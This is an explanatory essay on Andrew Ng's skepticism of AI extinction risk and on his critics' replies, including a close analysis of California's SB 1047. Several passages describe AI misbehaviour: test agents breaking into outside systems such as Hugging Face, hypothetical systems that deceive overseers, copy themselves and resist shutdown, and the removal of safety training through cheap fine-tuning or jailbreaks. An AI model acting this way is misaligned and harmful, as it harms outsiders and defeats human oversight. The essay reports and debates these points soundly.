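# Andrew Ng's Skepticism of AI Risk and the Replies of His Critics

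## What has Andrew Ng said about AI risk, and who has answered him?

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. Since about 2015 he has argued that fears of AI killing everyone are far-fetched, and since 2023 he has accused large companies of feeding those fears to shape the law. The AI safety community, the researchers, writers and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, has responded to both claims. Some also dispute his account of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

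Most of the dispute is about extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Writers on every side confuse the two. Ng used the wider term in the title of his June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, but asked only how AI could lead to extinction. Someone who finds extinction implausible still has to address the risk that people survive but permanently lose control.

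### Career and standing

Ng earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2002 and joined the Stanford faculty, where he later directed the AI laboratory. In 2011 he helped start Google Brain, where his team ran a neural network on 16,000 processor cores that learned to recognize cats from unlabeled YouTube videos. He founded Coursera with his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller in 2012, served as chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017, and then set up DeepLearning.AI, which teaches machine learning online. In 2018 he unveiled AI Fund, which had $175 million to invest in AI startups. He joined Amazon's board in 2024.

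Engineers listen to Ng partly because he taught many of them. By 2023 some eight million people had taken his courses, and his former students include the prominent researchers Ian Goodfellow and Pieter Abbeel. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that he also worked with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who now run Anthropic and OpenAI, earlier in their careers. For legislators, he is a technical authority who explains his views using comparisons to blenders and motors. In December 2023 he gave written evidence to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which US senators heard from people in the field.

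Ng's credentials don't settle much, though. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose standing in the field is at least as high, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Ng wrote at the time that he really respects them both. Ng also funds AI startups, so he benefits financially, other things equal, when models are cheap and regulation is light. His arguments should be checked carefully for that reason, but not presumed wrong.

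Many of those arguments first appeared in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter for "engineers, executives, and enthusiasts," according to Ghost's *The Batch* page. An issue usually opens with a letter signed "Andrew," followed by news articles without his signature. The letter and the articles can differ a good deal in tone. In *Halloween 2026* (2026), Ng uses a letter of a few lines to call fear-mongering an old tactic for winning publicity or influencing investors and politicians. Directly below it, the newsletter's writers describe at length how AI agents being tested at several companies broke into outside systems. Ng publishes those articles, but only the letters are reliable evidence of his views.

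### Why he wants the law to address applications

Ng gave the fullest account of his position in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He describes AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the internet and the internal combustion engine. People can misuse any of these, but together they have done as much for human wellbeing as almost anything else, and he expects the same of AI.

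Ng then separates technology from application. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. Nobody can say in general what makes a motor safe, because that depends on what someone builds with it, but anyone can list what they want from a blender. A model that engineers are still testing in a company's datacenter, where no customer can reach it, is like the motor. Once a team turns it into software for medical diagnosis, regulators know which outcomes they want and which they don't, and can write rules accordingly.

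A White House executive order that autumn treated the amount of computation behind a model as a marker of its risk. Ng objected that this was like regulating motors by horsepower. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argued that either can power machinery in a bioweapons lab, so governments should regulate the weapons. He proposed regulating AI by the nature of the application and its reach instead of by model size. A chatbot company with 100 million users would have much heavier duties than a research project with 100, and could better afford them.

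Ng has proposed a substantive regulatory program. He asked Congress to require large platforms to open up to government agencies, academics and journalists. He also asked it to fund NIST, the federal standards agency, and the Department of Energy so that their staff could write concrete catastrophe scenarios and estimate the odds of each. In his letter *Keep Open Source Free*, he praised the EU's AI Act for regulating particular uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, but objected to the reporting duties it places on companies that develop the underlying models.

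Human expertise is expensive, so few people can hire a specialist doctor or a private tutor whenever they need one. Ng's arguments rest on the claim that AI could make something similar cheap for everybody. AI could also help with climate change and pandemic response. A law that slows AI down would therefore do harm of its own, and Ng is right that an honest estimate of catastrophic risk has to subtract the risks that AI reduces.

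The motor comparison works best for misuse, where a person does damage with a tool. It works much less well for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the feared system as autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. Motors do none of these things, and if an AI system ever did, it might do so in the datacenter, before anyone had built an application for Ng's rules to cover.

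*Halloween 2026* describes a relevant case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents that ran on unreleased models and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Ng's terms, this was technology and hardly yet an application. He could reply that computer-crime law already covers break-ins, or that the solution is better engineering. The Batch's writers took roughly the second view, calling for better safety practices, "especially for models still in testing," and rejecting a pause in development. They may well be right about the solution, but the case shows that a model can harm outsiders before it becomes a product, and a scheme that starts with products has trouble accounting for that.

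### The risks he accepts

Ng accepts that AI can do harm. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* he listed bias and unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power. In his Senate statement he added disinformation, and he wondered whether companies that sell simulated boyfriends and girlfriends might be manipulating lonely customers for profit. He also discussed cyberattacks and bioweapons, two dangers that worry the AI safety community. He thought defenders would generally gain more than attackers from tools that find software flaws, but he called it a realistic risk that a hostile state with advanced AI might attack a regional bank that had none. He thought the laboratory work needed for bioweapons would stay hard even with AI's help, and he wanted the government to study the steps in detail so that it could block them.

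Ng's oldest worry about AI is job loss. Around 2015, he told Splinter in *The case against killer robots* that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm laborers. In a 2017 interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, he complained that talk of evil AI was covering up this more serious problem. He has since become less worried. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter of March 2026, he still called job loss a real problem but accused companies that had over-hired during the pandemic of using AI as an excuse for layoffs. He has also told readers this year to expect no "jobpocalypse."

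Ng's concern about concentration of power connects his list of risks to his politics. He fears regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves, for example by burdening smaller rivals. The rivals he has in mind often depend on open-weight models (Ng usually says "open source"), whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He sees these models as a check on the biggest companies and as a safety measure, reasoning that flaws get fixed faster when everyone can look for them.

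Over time, Ng has become more sympathetic to some worries about AI and less favorable to regulation. In the March 2026 letter, he called AI-enabled warfare alarming and said he respected the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, but he also backed a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. In a later letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he discussed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable ones, and their effect on security. "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk," he wrote. But he advised governments that doubt their own judgment to hold back, arguing that no regulation is often better than too much.

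### The claims in order

- About 2015: Ng tells Splinter that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars.
- Spring 2023: with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, he opposes a proposed six-month moratorium on training the most powerful systems, in a conversation that survives as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.
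- June 2023: he responds to the extinction statement with "I don't get it" and promises to talk to people who do.
- October 2023: in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he reports that their arguments were vague, and he accuses lobbyists for large companies of using the fear to win licensing rules that would impede open source.
- December 2023: he tells the Senate forum that he sees no plausible path to extinction, with an illustrative estimate of one in ten million over a century.
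- June 2024: he opens his campaign against SB 1047 in The Batch with *Blenders Versus Bombs*, where he argues that the bill could make model builders liable for what other people do with their models.
- September 2026: he tells Bloomberg TV that the warnings are "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry is stoking them again, as Constantin reports.

Ng's skepticism of AI risk has hardly changed in eleven years, but his arguments for it have. In 2015 he argued that dangerous AI was perhaps hundreds of years off and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. By 2023 he was arguing that the other side's scenarios were vague and questioning the motives of some of the people who spread them. A good reply to one of these arguments can leave the others unanswered.

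### The critics

The first answers came from LessWrong, a forum where many members of the AI safety community write. In a 2015 discussion there titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), one commenter objected that Ng had assumed the point in dispute by choosing as his example a problem that would be plainly absurd to work on now.

Ng's academic critics are harder to dismiss as outsiders. Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, for which he received a Turing Award and later a Nobel Prize in physics. In 2015 Ng could answer Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom did AI research, on behalf of "those of us shipping AI technology," but that argument doesn't work against Russell and Hinton. Both signed the August 2024 letter to California's governor and legislative leaders in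 which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation." Because the letter was not addressed to Ng, it gives their position without answering his objections one by one.

Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who writes very long weekly surveys of AI news and reads legislation closely. In *AI #69*, from June 2024, he estimated that he had been one of about five people who understood a particular exemption in SB 1047. He takes short timelines seriously, and wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more of an essayist and more interested in whether an argument's form is sound. Garrison Lovely is a journalist who covers AI companies and the fights over regulating them.

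Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, favors regulation but agrees with Ng that the extinction forecasts are poor. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon's announcement set off a surge of public attention in September 2026. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that he had never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to kill every last person. Ng had made much the same complaint three years earlier. Unlike Ng, Marcus thinks there is good reason to believe that at least some of the AI companies mean what they say about AI risk. He also thinks that a decade of doom talk has made those companies richer and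 more powerful, and he counts that concentration of power among the real dangers.

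## Is extinction from AI too remote or too unclear to worry about?

The best-known reply to Ng on extinction, by Stuart Russell, deals mainly with Ng's 2015 argument that dangerous AI was too remote to work on. It deals less with Ng's later complaint that he couldn't see how AI would kill everyone.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng imagined that hundreds of years from now, people have colonized Mars and are dying of pollution because it is overcrowded. If someone asked how he could not care about those deaths, he would answer that working on the problem today achieves nothing. He thought the same of AI turning evil, which might be hundreds or thousands of years away: "I don't know how to productively work on that."

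Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars combines the claim that dangerous AI is centuries away with the claim that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Ng inferred the second from the first, but researchers can make early progress on a distant problem or have no idea where to begin on a close one. If nobody could do useful work yet, that would justify Ng's choice of what to work on even if dangerous AI were ten years away, but it wouldn't be a reason to feel calm.

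LessWrong's first reaction was milder than the later quarrels might suggest. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, one reader thought Ng's remark about productive work was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive." Another pointed out that people were arguing about how soon advanced AI would come and whether it would resemble a Hollywood villain, while Ng's short objection was that he saw no fruitful open problem. This reader said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, was uncertain about timing and thought nobody should feel confident of having enough time. Others disliked the word "evil" because they feared programs that pursue something their programmers never intended. A skeptic answered that fire burns people too, and nobody stopped using it to wait for proof that it was safe. One commenter listed Ng, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among the serious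 people who called AI risk overhyped, though Bengio signed the extinction statement eight years later.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell accepts for the sake of argument that the danger may be distant, but replies that when to start work also depends on how long people need to find a solution and put it in place. If the danger is 100 years away and the solution takes 30, people can wait 70 years, but they can only work this out if they know how long the solution takes. Russell imagines astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Governments would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed.

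Russell also objects that the comparison is persuasive for an irrelevant reason. Moving billions of people to Mars sounds absurd because hardly anyone is trying to do it, whereas companies and governments already put enormous resources into making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat when they get there.

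I think the point about timing is simply correct, and it defeats the step from "centuries away" to "no reason to start."

The asteroid comparison leaves a good deal unproved, though. Astronomers who find an asteroid know its path and what the impact would do, while people dispute whether AI poses a danger at all. People preparing for an asteroid would also know roughly what to build, and Ng complained that he didn't know this for AI. Russell does offer a research problem elsewhere in the article. He wants to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective that they can't specify completely. How useful that work is depends on how closely later systems resemble such a machine.

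Ng's forecast looks worse now than when he made it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #5* recalled his Mars remark while reporting that AI was developing faster than Geoffrey Hinton had expected. Ng's Senate estimate from the same year covers the next 100 years and makes no allowance for the chance that sufficiently capable AI never arrives.

The claim about research hasn't held up much better. By the end of 2023 Ng was saying that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made chatbots much safer. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a 2017 interview in which Dario Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Paul Christiano. That year the two co-wrote one of the papers that established the method. Ng could reply that the method was good engineering for chatbots but didn't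 solve the distant problem he had in mind. Still, people who worried about that problem had found something productive to do within two years of his remark.

### Asking for a path

In *Existential Risk?*, his letter of June 2023, Ng wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and asked readers to suggest whom he should talk to. He also gave reasons for doubt, among them that new technologies have often set off moral panics, including fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. That history is a fair reason to start out skeptical, though Ng conceded that prominent scientists shared the current fear about AI.

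Lang (2023), in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*, passed Ng's request on to LessWrong, where readers suggested Christiano, Bengio, and Rob Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. The discussion also distinguished three scenarios. Someone might tell an AI to destroy humanity. Someone might tell it to help humanity, and it might get this badly wrong. Or someone might give it a dull task, such as fixing code, and it might adopt dangerous intermediate goals.

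The issue of The Batch that carried Ng's request, *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI; LAION Tests Copyright Law*, also contained some answers. It reported a blog post in which Bengio described how people might build rogue AIs and how these might cause catastrophic harm. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* summarized a similar list from him, which included badly specified goals, harmful subgoals that an AI adopts in pursuit of a broader target, and a kind of evolutionary pressure toward selfish behavior. Bengio was writing for a general audience and was not replying to Ng.

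Ng talked to Hinton. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, Hinton wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus as climate scientists had, because otherwise people could pick whichever expert suited their agenda. He thought researchers first needed to agree on whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Ng wrote in *Does AI Understand the World?* that he and Hinton both believed language models do understand the world.

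Ng's main evidence that chatbots do more than parrot words was an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never told it the rules or that a board existed, yet its internal activity came to represent the position of the pieces and the legal moves. So Ng's skepticism doesn't depend on dismissing chatbots as parrots. Hinton considered disagreement on this point an obstacle to consensus, but he and Ng agreed on it and still disagreed about extinction.

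In October 2023, in the letter that opened The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, Ng reported back that people had told him a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might drive humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to "it could happen." He added that he couldn't prove AI harmless any more than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

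Ng's account of several months of conversations is thin. He names nobody he spoke to and gives each worry about half a sentence, so a reader can't tell whether the arguments were vague or his summary was. He also leaves out intermediate goals, the mechanism that Russell and Bengio both describe. In Russell's version, a machine with almost any objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Ng's comparison with aliens has the same weakness as the one with Mars, because nobody is spending heavily to bring aliens here.

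Ng still has a point, because Russell explains fairly specifically how people might lose control of a capable machine but is much less specific about how everyone then dies. Russell would say that nobody can supply that part in advance. He compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares." A spectator can predict that AlphaGo will win without predicting its moves, but the spectator has seen it win many games, and there is no such record for AI against humanity. Russell also complains that skeptics haven't explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control. But they only need to show that the chance of disaster is very small, which Ng later tried to do.

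### Trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone

Ng described an experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter of December 2023. GPT-4 could call functions that a user supplied, and Ng gave it a pretend function for starting a global nuclear war. Then he told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are the biggest cause of them. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that the chance of an AI wiping us out by accident, in pursuit of an innocent but badly specified goal, "seems vanishingly small."

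This is decent evidence against one old picture of the danger, described by Russell, in which machines pursue a fixed objective and ignore whatever it omits. Ng omitted the condition that people should stay alive, and GPT-4 supplied it. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist, contains a general version of this argument. The optimist calls systems built on language models "a statistical mirror of human common sense." The pessimist answers that their odd failures, such as getting stuck on a repeated phrase, illustrate why alignment is hard.

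Good behavior can also be shallow. *ChatGPT's "fuzzy alignment" isn't evidence of AGI alignment* describes how ChatGPT refused to explain how to kill a banana, saying it couldn't help to harm plants, but then explained how to cut down a tree. Its refusal didn't follow from a principle it applied consistently. Neither piece is a reply to Ng, but the banana example is a reason to wonder why GPT-4 didn't call the nuclear function.

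Ng doesn't say how many attempts he made. When an event never occurs in a series of independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its true rate, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by the number of trials. Fifty attempts would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to about 6%. Ng told the Senate that the chance of a leading AI system going rogue was under 1 in 1,000. To support that figure by this method, he would have needed about 3,000 attempts, and they would have tested only GPT-4 in one made-up situation.

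Ng's opponents had not predicted that GPT-4 would fail his test, either. TechSpot's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* remarked that starting doomsday isn't as simple as asking ChatGPT to destroy everyone. Six months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had insisted in another argument that nobody was claiming current models posed an existential threat. The worry is about later systems, and a test like Ng's becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that could deceive its testers would also pass. The agents that acted outside their instructions and broke into other systems in 2026 are serious exceptions to Ng's statement that models obey the law by default.

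Ng thought deliberate misuse deserved more study than accidents. He used Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, to explain why he doubted that AI would help much with bioweapons. If a tool speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains. This reasoning is sound for a tool that helps with one step, but it is less reassuring if AI comes to help with most of the steps.

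### One in ten million or one in ten

In a 2023 post, Ng strengthened his argument that AI reduces other risks. He added asteroids to his earlier examples of pandemics and climate change, and concluded that people who want humanity to survive should make AI go faster. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #14* (2023), asked whether this should persuade someone who thinks superintelligent AI has a better than even chance of killing everyone, and it obviously shouldn't. Mowshowitz added that anyone who brings up asteroids here isn't doing the math.

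That is a little unfair to Ng. An impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one in a million chance per century. Ng's figure for AI is ten times lower, so his ranking makes sense if that figure is right.

In his Senate statement, Ng reached his estimate by listing the steps that one catastrophe would require, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying them. The right-hand column below shows the result if each of his figures is ten times too low.

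| Step | Ng's estimate | Ten times higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it or stop it | under 1% | 10% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | under 1% | 10% |
| All three within 100 years | under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | under 800 | 800,000 |

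Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable, so readers shouldn't treat it as his considered forecast. He did say he believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small. The method is reasonable, and critics can see which assumptions to challenge.

The second step is the weakest. Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Companies build their leading models in similar ways, so a flaw that turned one model against people might well be present in the others, which would then make poor guards. If the second estimate were 50%, the overall probability would rise to 1 in 200,000. The calculation also covers only one scenario, leaving out bioweapons, gradual loss of control and anything that nobody has thought of yet.

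AI researchers as a group give far higher estimates. Alexander reports a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. If that 10% were entirely the chance of extinction, the expected deaths would number 800 million, a million times Ng's figure.

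The two numbers measure different things. Ng estimated the chance of extinction by one route within a century. The researchers were considering any route, and the wording Alexander quotes sets no deadline. Their answers also include futures in which people survive without power, so 800 million is too high a death toll to infer from a 10% answer. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for the gap. If only a tenth of the researchers' 10% is the chance of extinction, and they overestimate that chance a hundredfold, the result is still 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure.

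Ng distrusts averages of opinion. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who observed that people who are asked about a tsunami picture one and then overestimate its probability. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. Researchers know how to build AI systems, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Ng doesn't have one either, and his three figures are also one person's opinions.

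The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe. In his June 2023 letter, Ng cited Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority in AI doesn't share the fears of the "loud AI Safety crowd." Conference authors aren't the whole field, and someone can put the risk at 10% and still go on building useful software. Even so, the survey gives little sign of such a majority, and 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

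People can also consider the risk low without accepting Ng's arguments. Mowshowitz, in *AI #43* (2023), criticized Ng for asking why people worry about "hypothetical" problems when there are present ones. He was applying to Ng a complaint by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who called this the worst reply to arguments about existential risk because it would work equally well against preparing for climate change. Belrose is an optimist who thinks that if people develop AI with human-level general abilities, humans are 99% likely to stay alive and in control. The remaining 1% includes loss of control as well as extinction, but it is 100,000 times Ng's figure.

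## Did Ng describe California's SB 1047 fairly?

Ng got the central requirement of SB 1047 wrong. Neither the version he attacked in June 2024 nor the final version in August required developers to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models. He was closer to the truth about open-weight developers. They would have struggled to release a model with dangerous abilities, as several of the bill's supporters conceded.

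People can judge the bill without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told a member of Congress in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that existential risks were not its focus. He was thinking of new pathogens and of cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

### What the bill required

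Ng's letter appeared in The Batch on June 5, 2024, and legislators amended the bill the same day. As amended, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied only to "covered models," which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million in computing to train, and hardly any existing model was that large.

A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. These disasters included mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks that do at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, and crimes on a similar scale committed by a model acting on its own.

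Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, it had to add reasonable safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of disaster remained. A developer could avoid most of these duties through a "limited duty exemption" if it gave reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one.

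LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four more rounds of amendment between then and late August. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption and replacing "hazardous capability" with "critical harm," which shifted the focus from what a model could do to the damage itself. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, criticized the loss of the exemption for raising costs without improving safety.

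The August amendments went further, largely following Anthropic's suggestions. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care," publish a redacted safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Legislators dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the proposed state agency to oversee developers. They also limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

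### Did it demand a guarantee?

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng extended the motor comparison from his Senate statement to liability. If a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but people would also lose blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines.

Ng then pointed out that nobody knows how to build a model that people can't adapt to harmful uses. Anyone with an open model's weights can strip out its safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around their safeguards. He concluded that it was "practically impossible" for a builder to ensure that nobody would use its model to cause harm on the scale the bill described.

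Ng was right about the technology, but the June 5 text didn't require developers to ensure any such thing. They had to provide "reasonable assurance," which the California Legislature defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty." Ng hedged his claim about liability, writing that the bill "may make builders of large AI models potentially liable," which is true of many safety laws. He dropped the hedge in his motor comparison, where the manufacturer is liable however careful it has been. Lawyers call that rule strict liability, and SB 1047 did not impose it.

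Ng has a partial excuse for his June letter. Legislators added that definition the day the letter came out, and he may well have been working from the previous text. Under that text, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarized it, a developer who wanted an exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which sounds much closer to a guarantee. But "reasonable assurance" was already in other parts of the bill, as Alexander had noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*.

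That excuse no longer applied by August 29, when Ng returned to the subject in his TIME essay *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024). By then the standard was reasonable care, roughly the caution a sensible person would use in the circumstances. Ng still objected that a provider can't guarantee "that no one will ever use it for nefarious purposes," and added that a pencil maker can't guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. He acknowledged that some amendments had made the bill "less bad," naming the end of criminal perjury and the dollar thresholds, but he didn't mention the change to reasonable care, which bore most directly on his main argument.

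Ng also wrote that developers below the thresholds were exempt from "some of the bill's requirements." Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a reading of the final text from August 2024, finds that they were exempt from nearly all of them. Some whistleblower protections still applied, as did separate rules for anyone renting out very large computing clusters.

Supporters, by contrast, complained that the June text was too weak. The day after Ng's letter, Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the bill "severely weakened" and blamed exaggerated claims and lobbyists.

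### Who should pay for a disaster?

Marcus answered Ng by name within days, in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. He accused Ng of being happy for society to "pick up the tab" for harms of half a billion dollars, and compared him to the owner of a factory that spews toxic chemicals. He also complained that Ng hadn't said whether the duty that would stifle developers was filing annual reports, installing an off switch, or testing for safety.

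The point about cost is a good one, because a criminal who takes down a power grid is unlikely to have $500 million. Under Ng's preferred rule, the victims would bear most of the loss, even if the developer knew its model could do this and released it anyway. Making careless developers pay also gives them a reason to look for the danger before releasing a model.

Marcus's question about duties is a weaker criticism, because Ng had said that he was worried about liability. In the TIME essay he added that developers found the requirements confusing and would have to hire "armies of lawyers." But he still named no particular provision, and the cost looks modest beside $100 million in computing. Mowshowitz thought the annual audit was the requirement most likely to add real expense, and he expected it to cost less than 1% of what the developer had spent on training.

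Marcus went too far when he said that people like Ng want "an absolute free pass for AI." Ng supports rules for applications, and that August he praised action against deepfake pornography and fake product reviews.

### Motors, explosives and models

Marcus preferred to compare AI to explosives. They have many legitimate uses, but governments still regulate how companies make and distribute them, who can buy them, and what sellers must report, rather than relying only on the police to deal with bombings.

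A bomb maker who can't get one company's motor can easily buy another, so no single manufacturer adds much to the danger. Whether an AI model is more like that motor or a stick of dynamite depends on what it can do, and SB 1047 included a test for this. The June definition of hazardous capability covered only models that made a disaster significantly easier to cause. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A model that resembled Ng's motor would have passed, although its developer would still have had to run the tests.

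Ng replies that safety is a property of applications rather than models, a principle he credits to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The principle works well for ordinary products, but a criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid won't submit that application for approval. The model's developer may be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the attack, and has to act before releasing the model. SB 1047 concentrated on cases of this kind, for which Ng's distinction is least useful.

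The explosives comparison also has a weakness, because many of the rules Marcus lists control who gets the explosives, and a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Comparable rules for AI would therefore mostly burden open models, as Ng feared. Marcus asked why open-source developers should be exempt if they can't certify that their products won't cause massive harm. That is a fair question, but in asking it he concedes that the rules would burden those developers.

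### A worked case

Suppose a company spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A stranger spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning the model to remove its safety training, then uses it to carry out a cyberattack that does $600 million in damage to a power grid. The table shows what the company's legal position would have been under each version of the bill, assuming the attack took place after the bill's penalties took effect in 2026.

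| Issue | Text of June 5 | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers for the cheap fine-tune? | The company | The company, on the usual reading |
| Who answers for a $40 million fine-tune? | The company | The fine-tuner |
| What did the company owe? | Reasonable safeguards, and no release at unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk |
| When could the state seek the largest fines? | After any violation | After a violation that causes harm or an imminent threat |
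| Maximum fine for a first violation | $20 million | $20 million |

The June and final versions of the bill assign responsibility for the $40 million fine-tune differently because legislators changed the threshold. In the June version, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model, which in this case would cost about $50 million. In the final version, it passed once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million.

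The final text is also oddly drafted. Read literally, it counts a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the stranger's version. Mowshowitz reads it as making the original developer responsible for cheaper fine-tunes, which is almost certainly what legislators meant. The company could hardly rely on the literal wording anyway, since the state could argue that the original model had materially enabled the attack.

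Besides imposing fines, which were the smaller part of the company's financial risk, a court could award damages, including punitive damages. The company couldn't protect itself with a license that made users accept all liability, because the bill's final text made such terms void.

Under both versions, the state would have had to show that the company broke one of its duties. The company would probably have won if it had tested the model with the safeguards removed and found that it gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. If its tests had shown that the model could carry out the attack without them, and the company published the weights anyway, it would probably have lost. The case would have been harder to decide if competent tests had missed the danger. A court would then have considered how good the company's safety protocol was, whether the company followed it, how it compared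 with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

Ng's motor manufacturer would be liable in all three situations.

### The burden on open models

Ng's objection still holds when the company knows that its model is dangerous. It can't release the weights safely, because it has no way to stop strangers from removing the safeguards. Determined people could remove them from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) defends the bill against most of its opponents' claims, but grants that the bill would make open release harder if a jury considered such a release careless.

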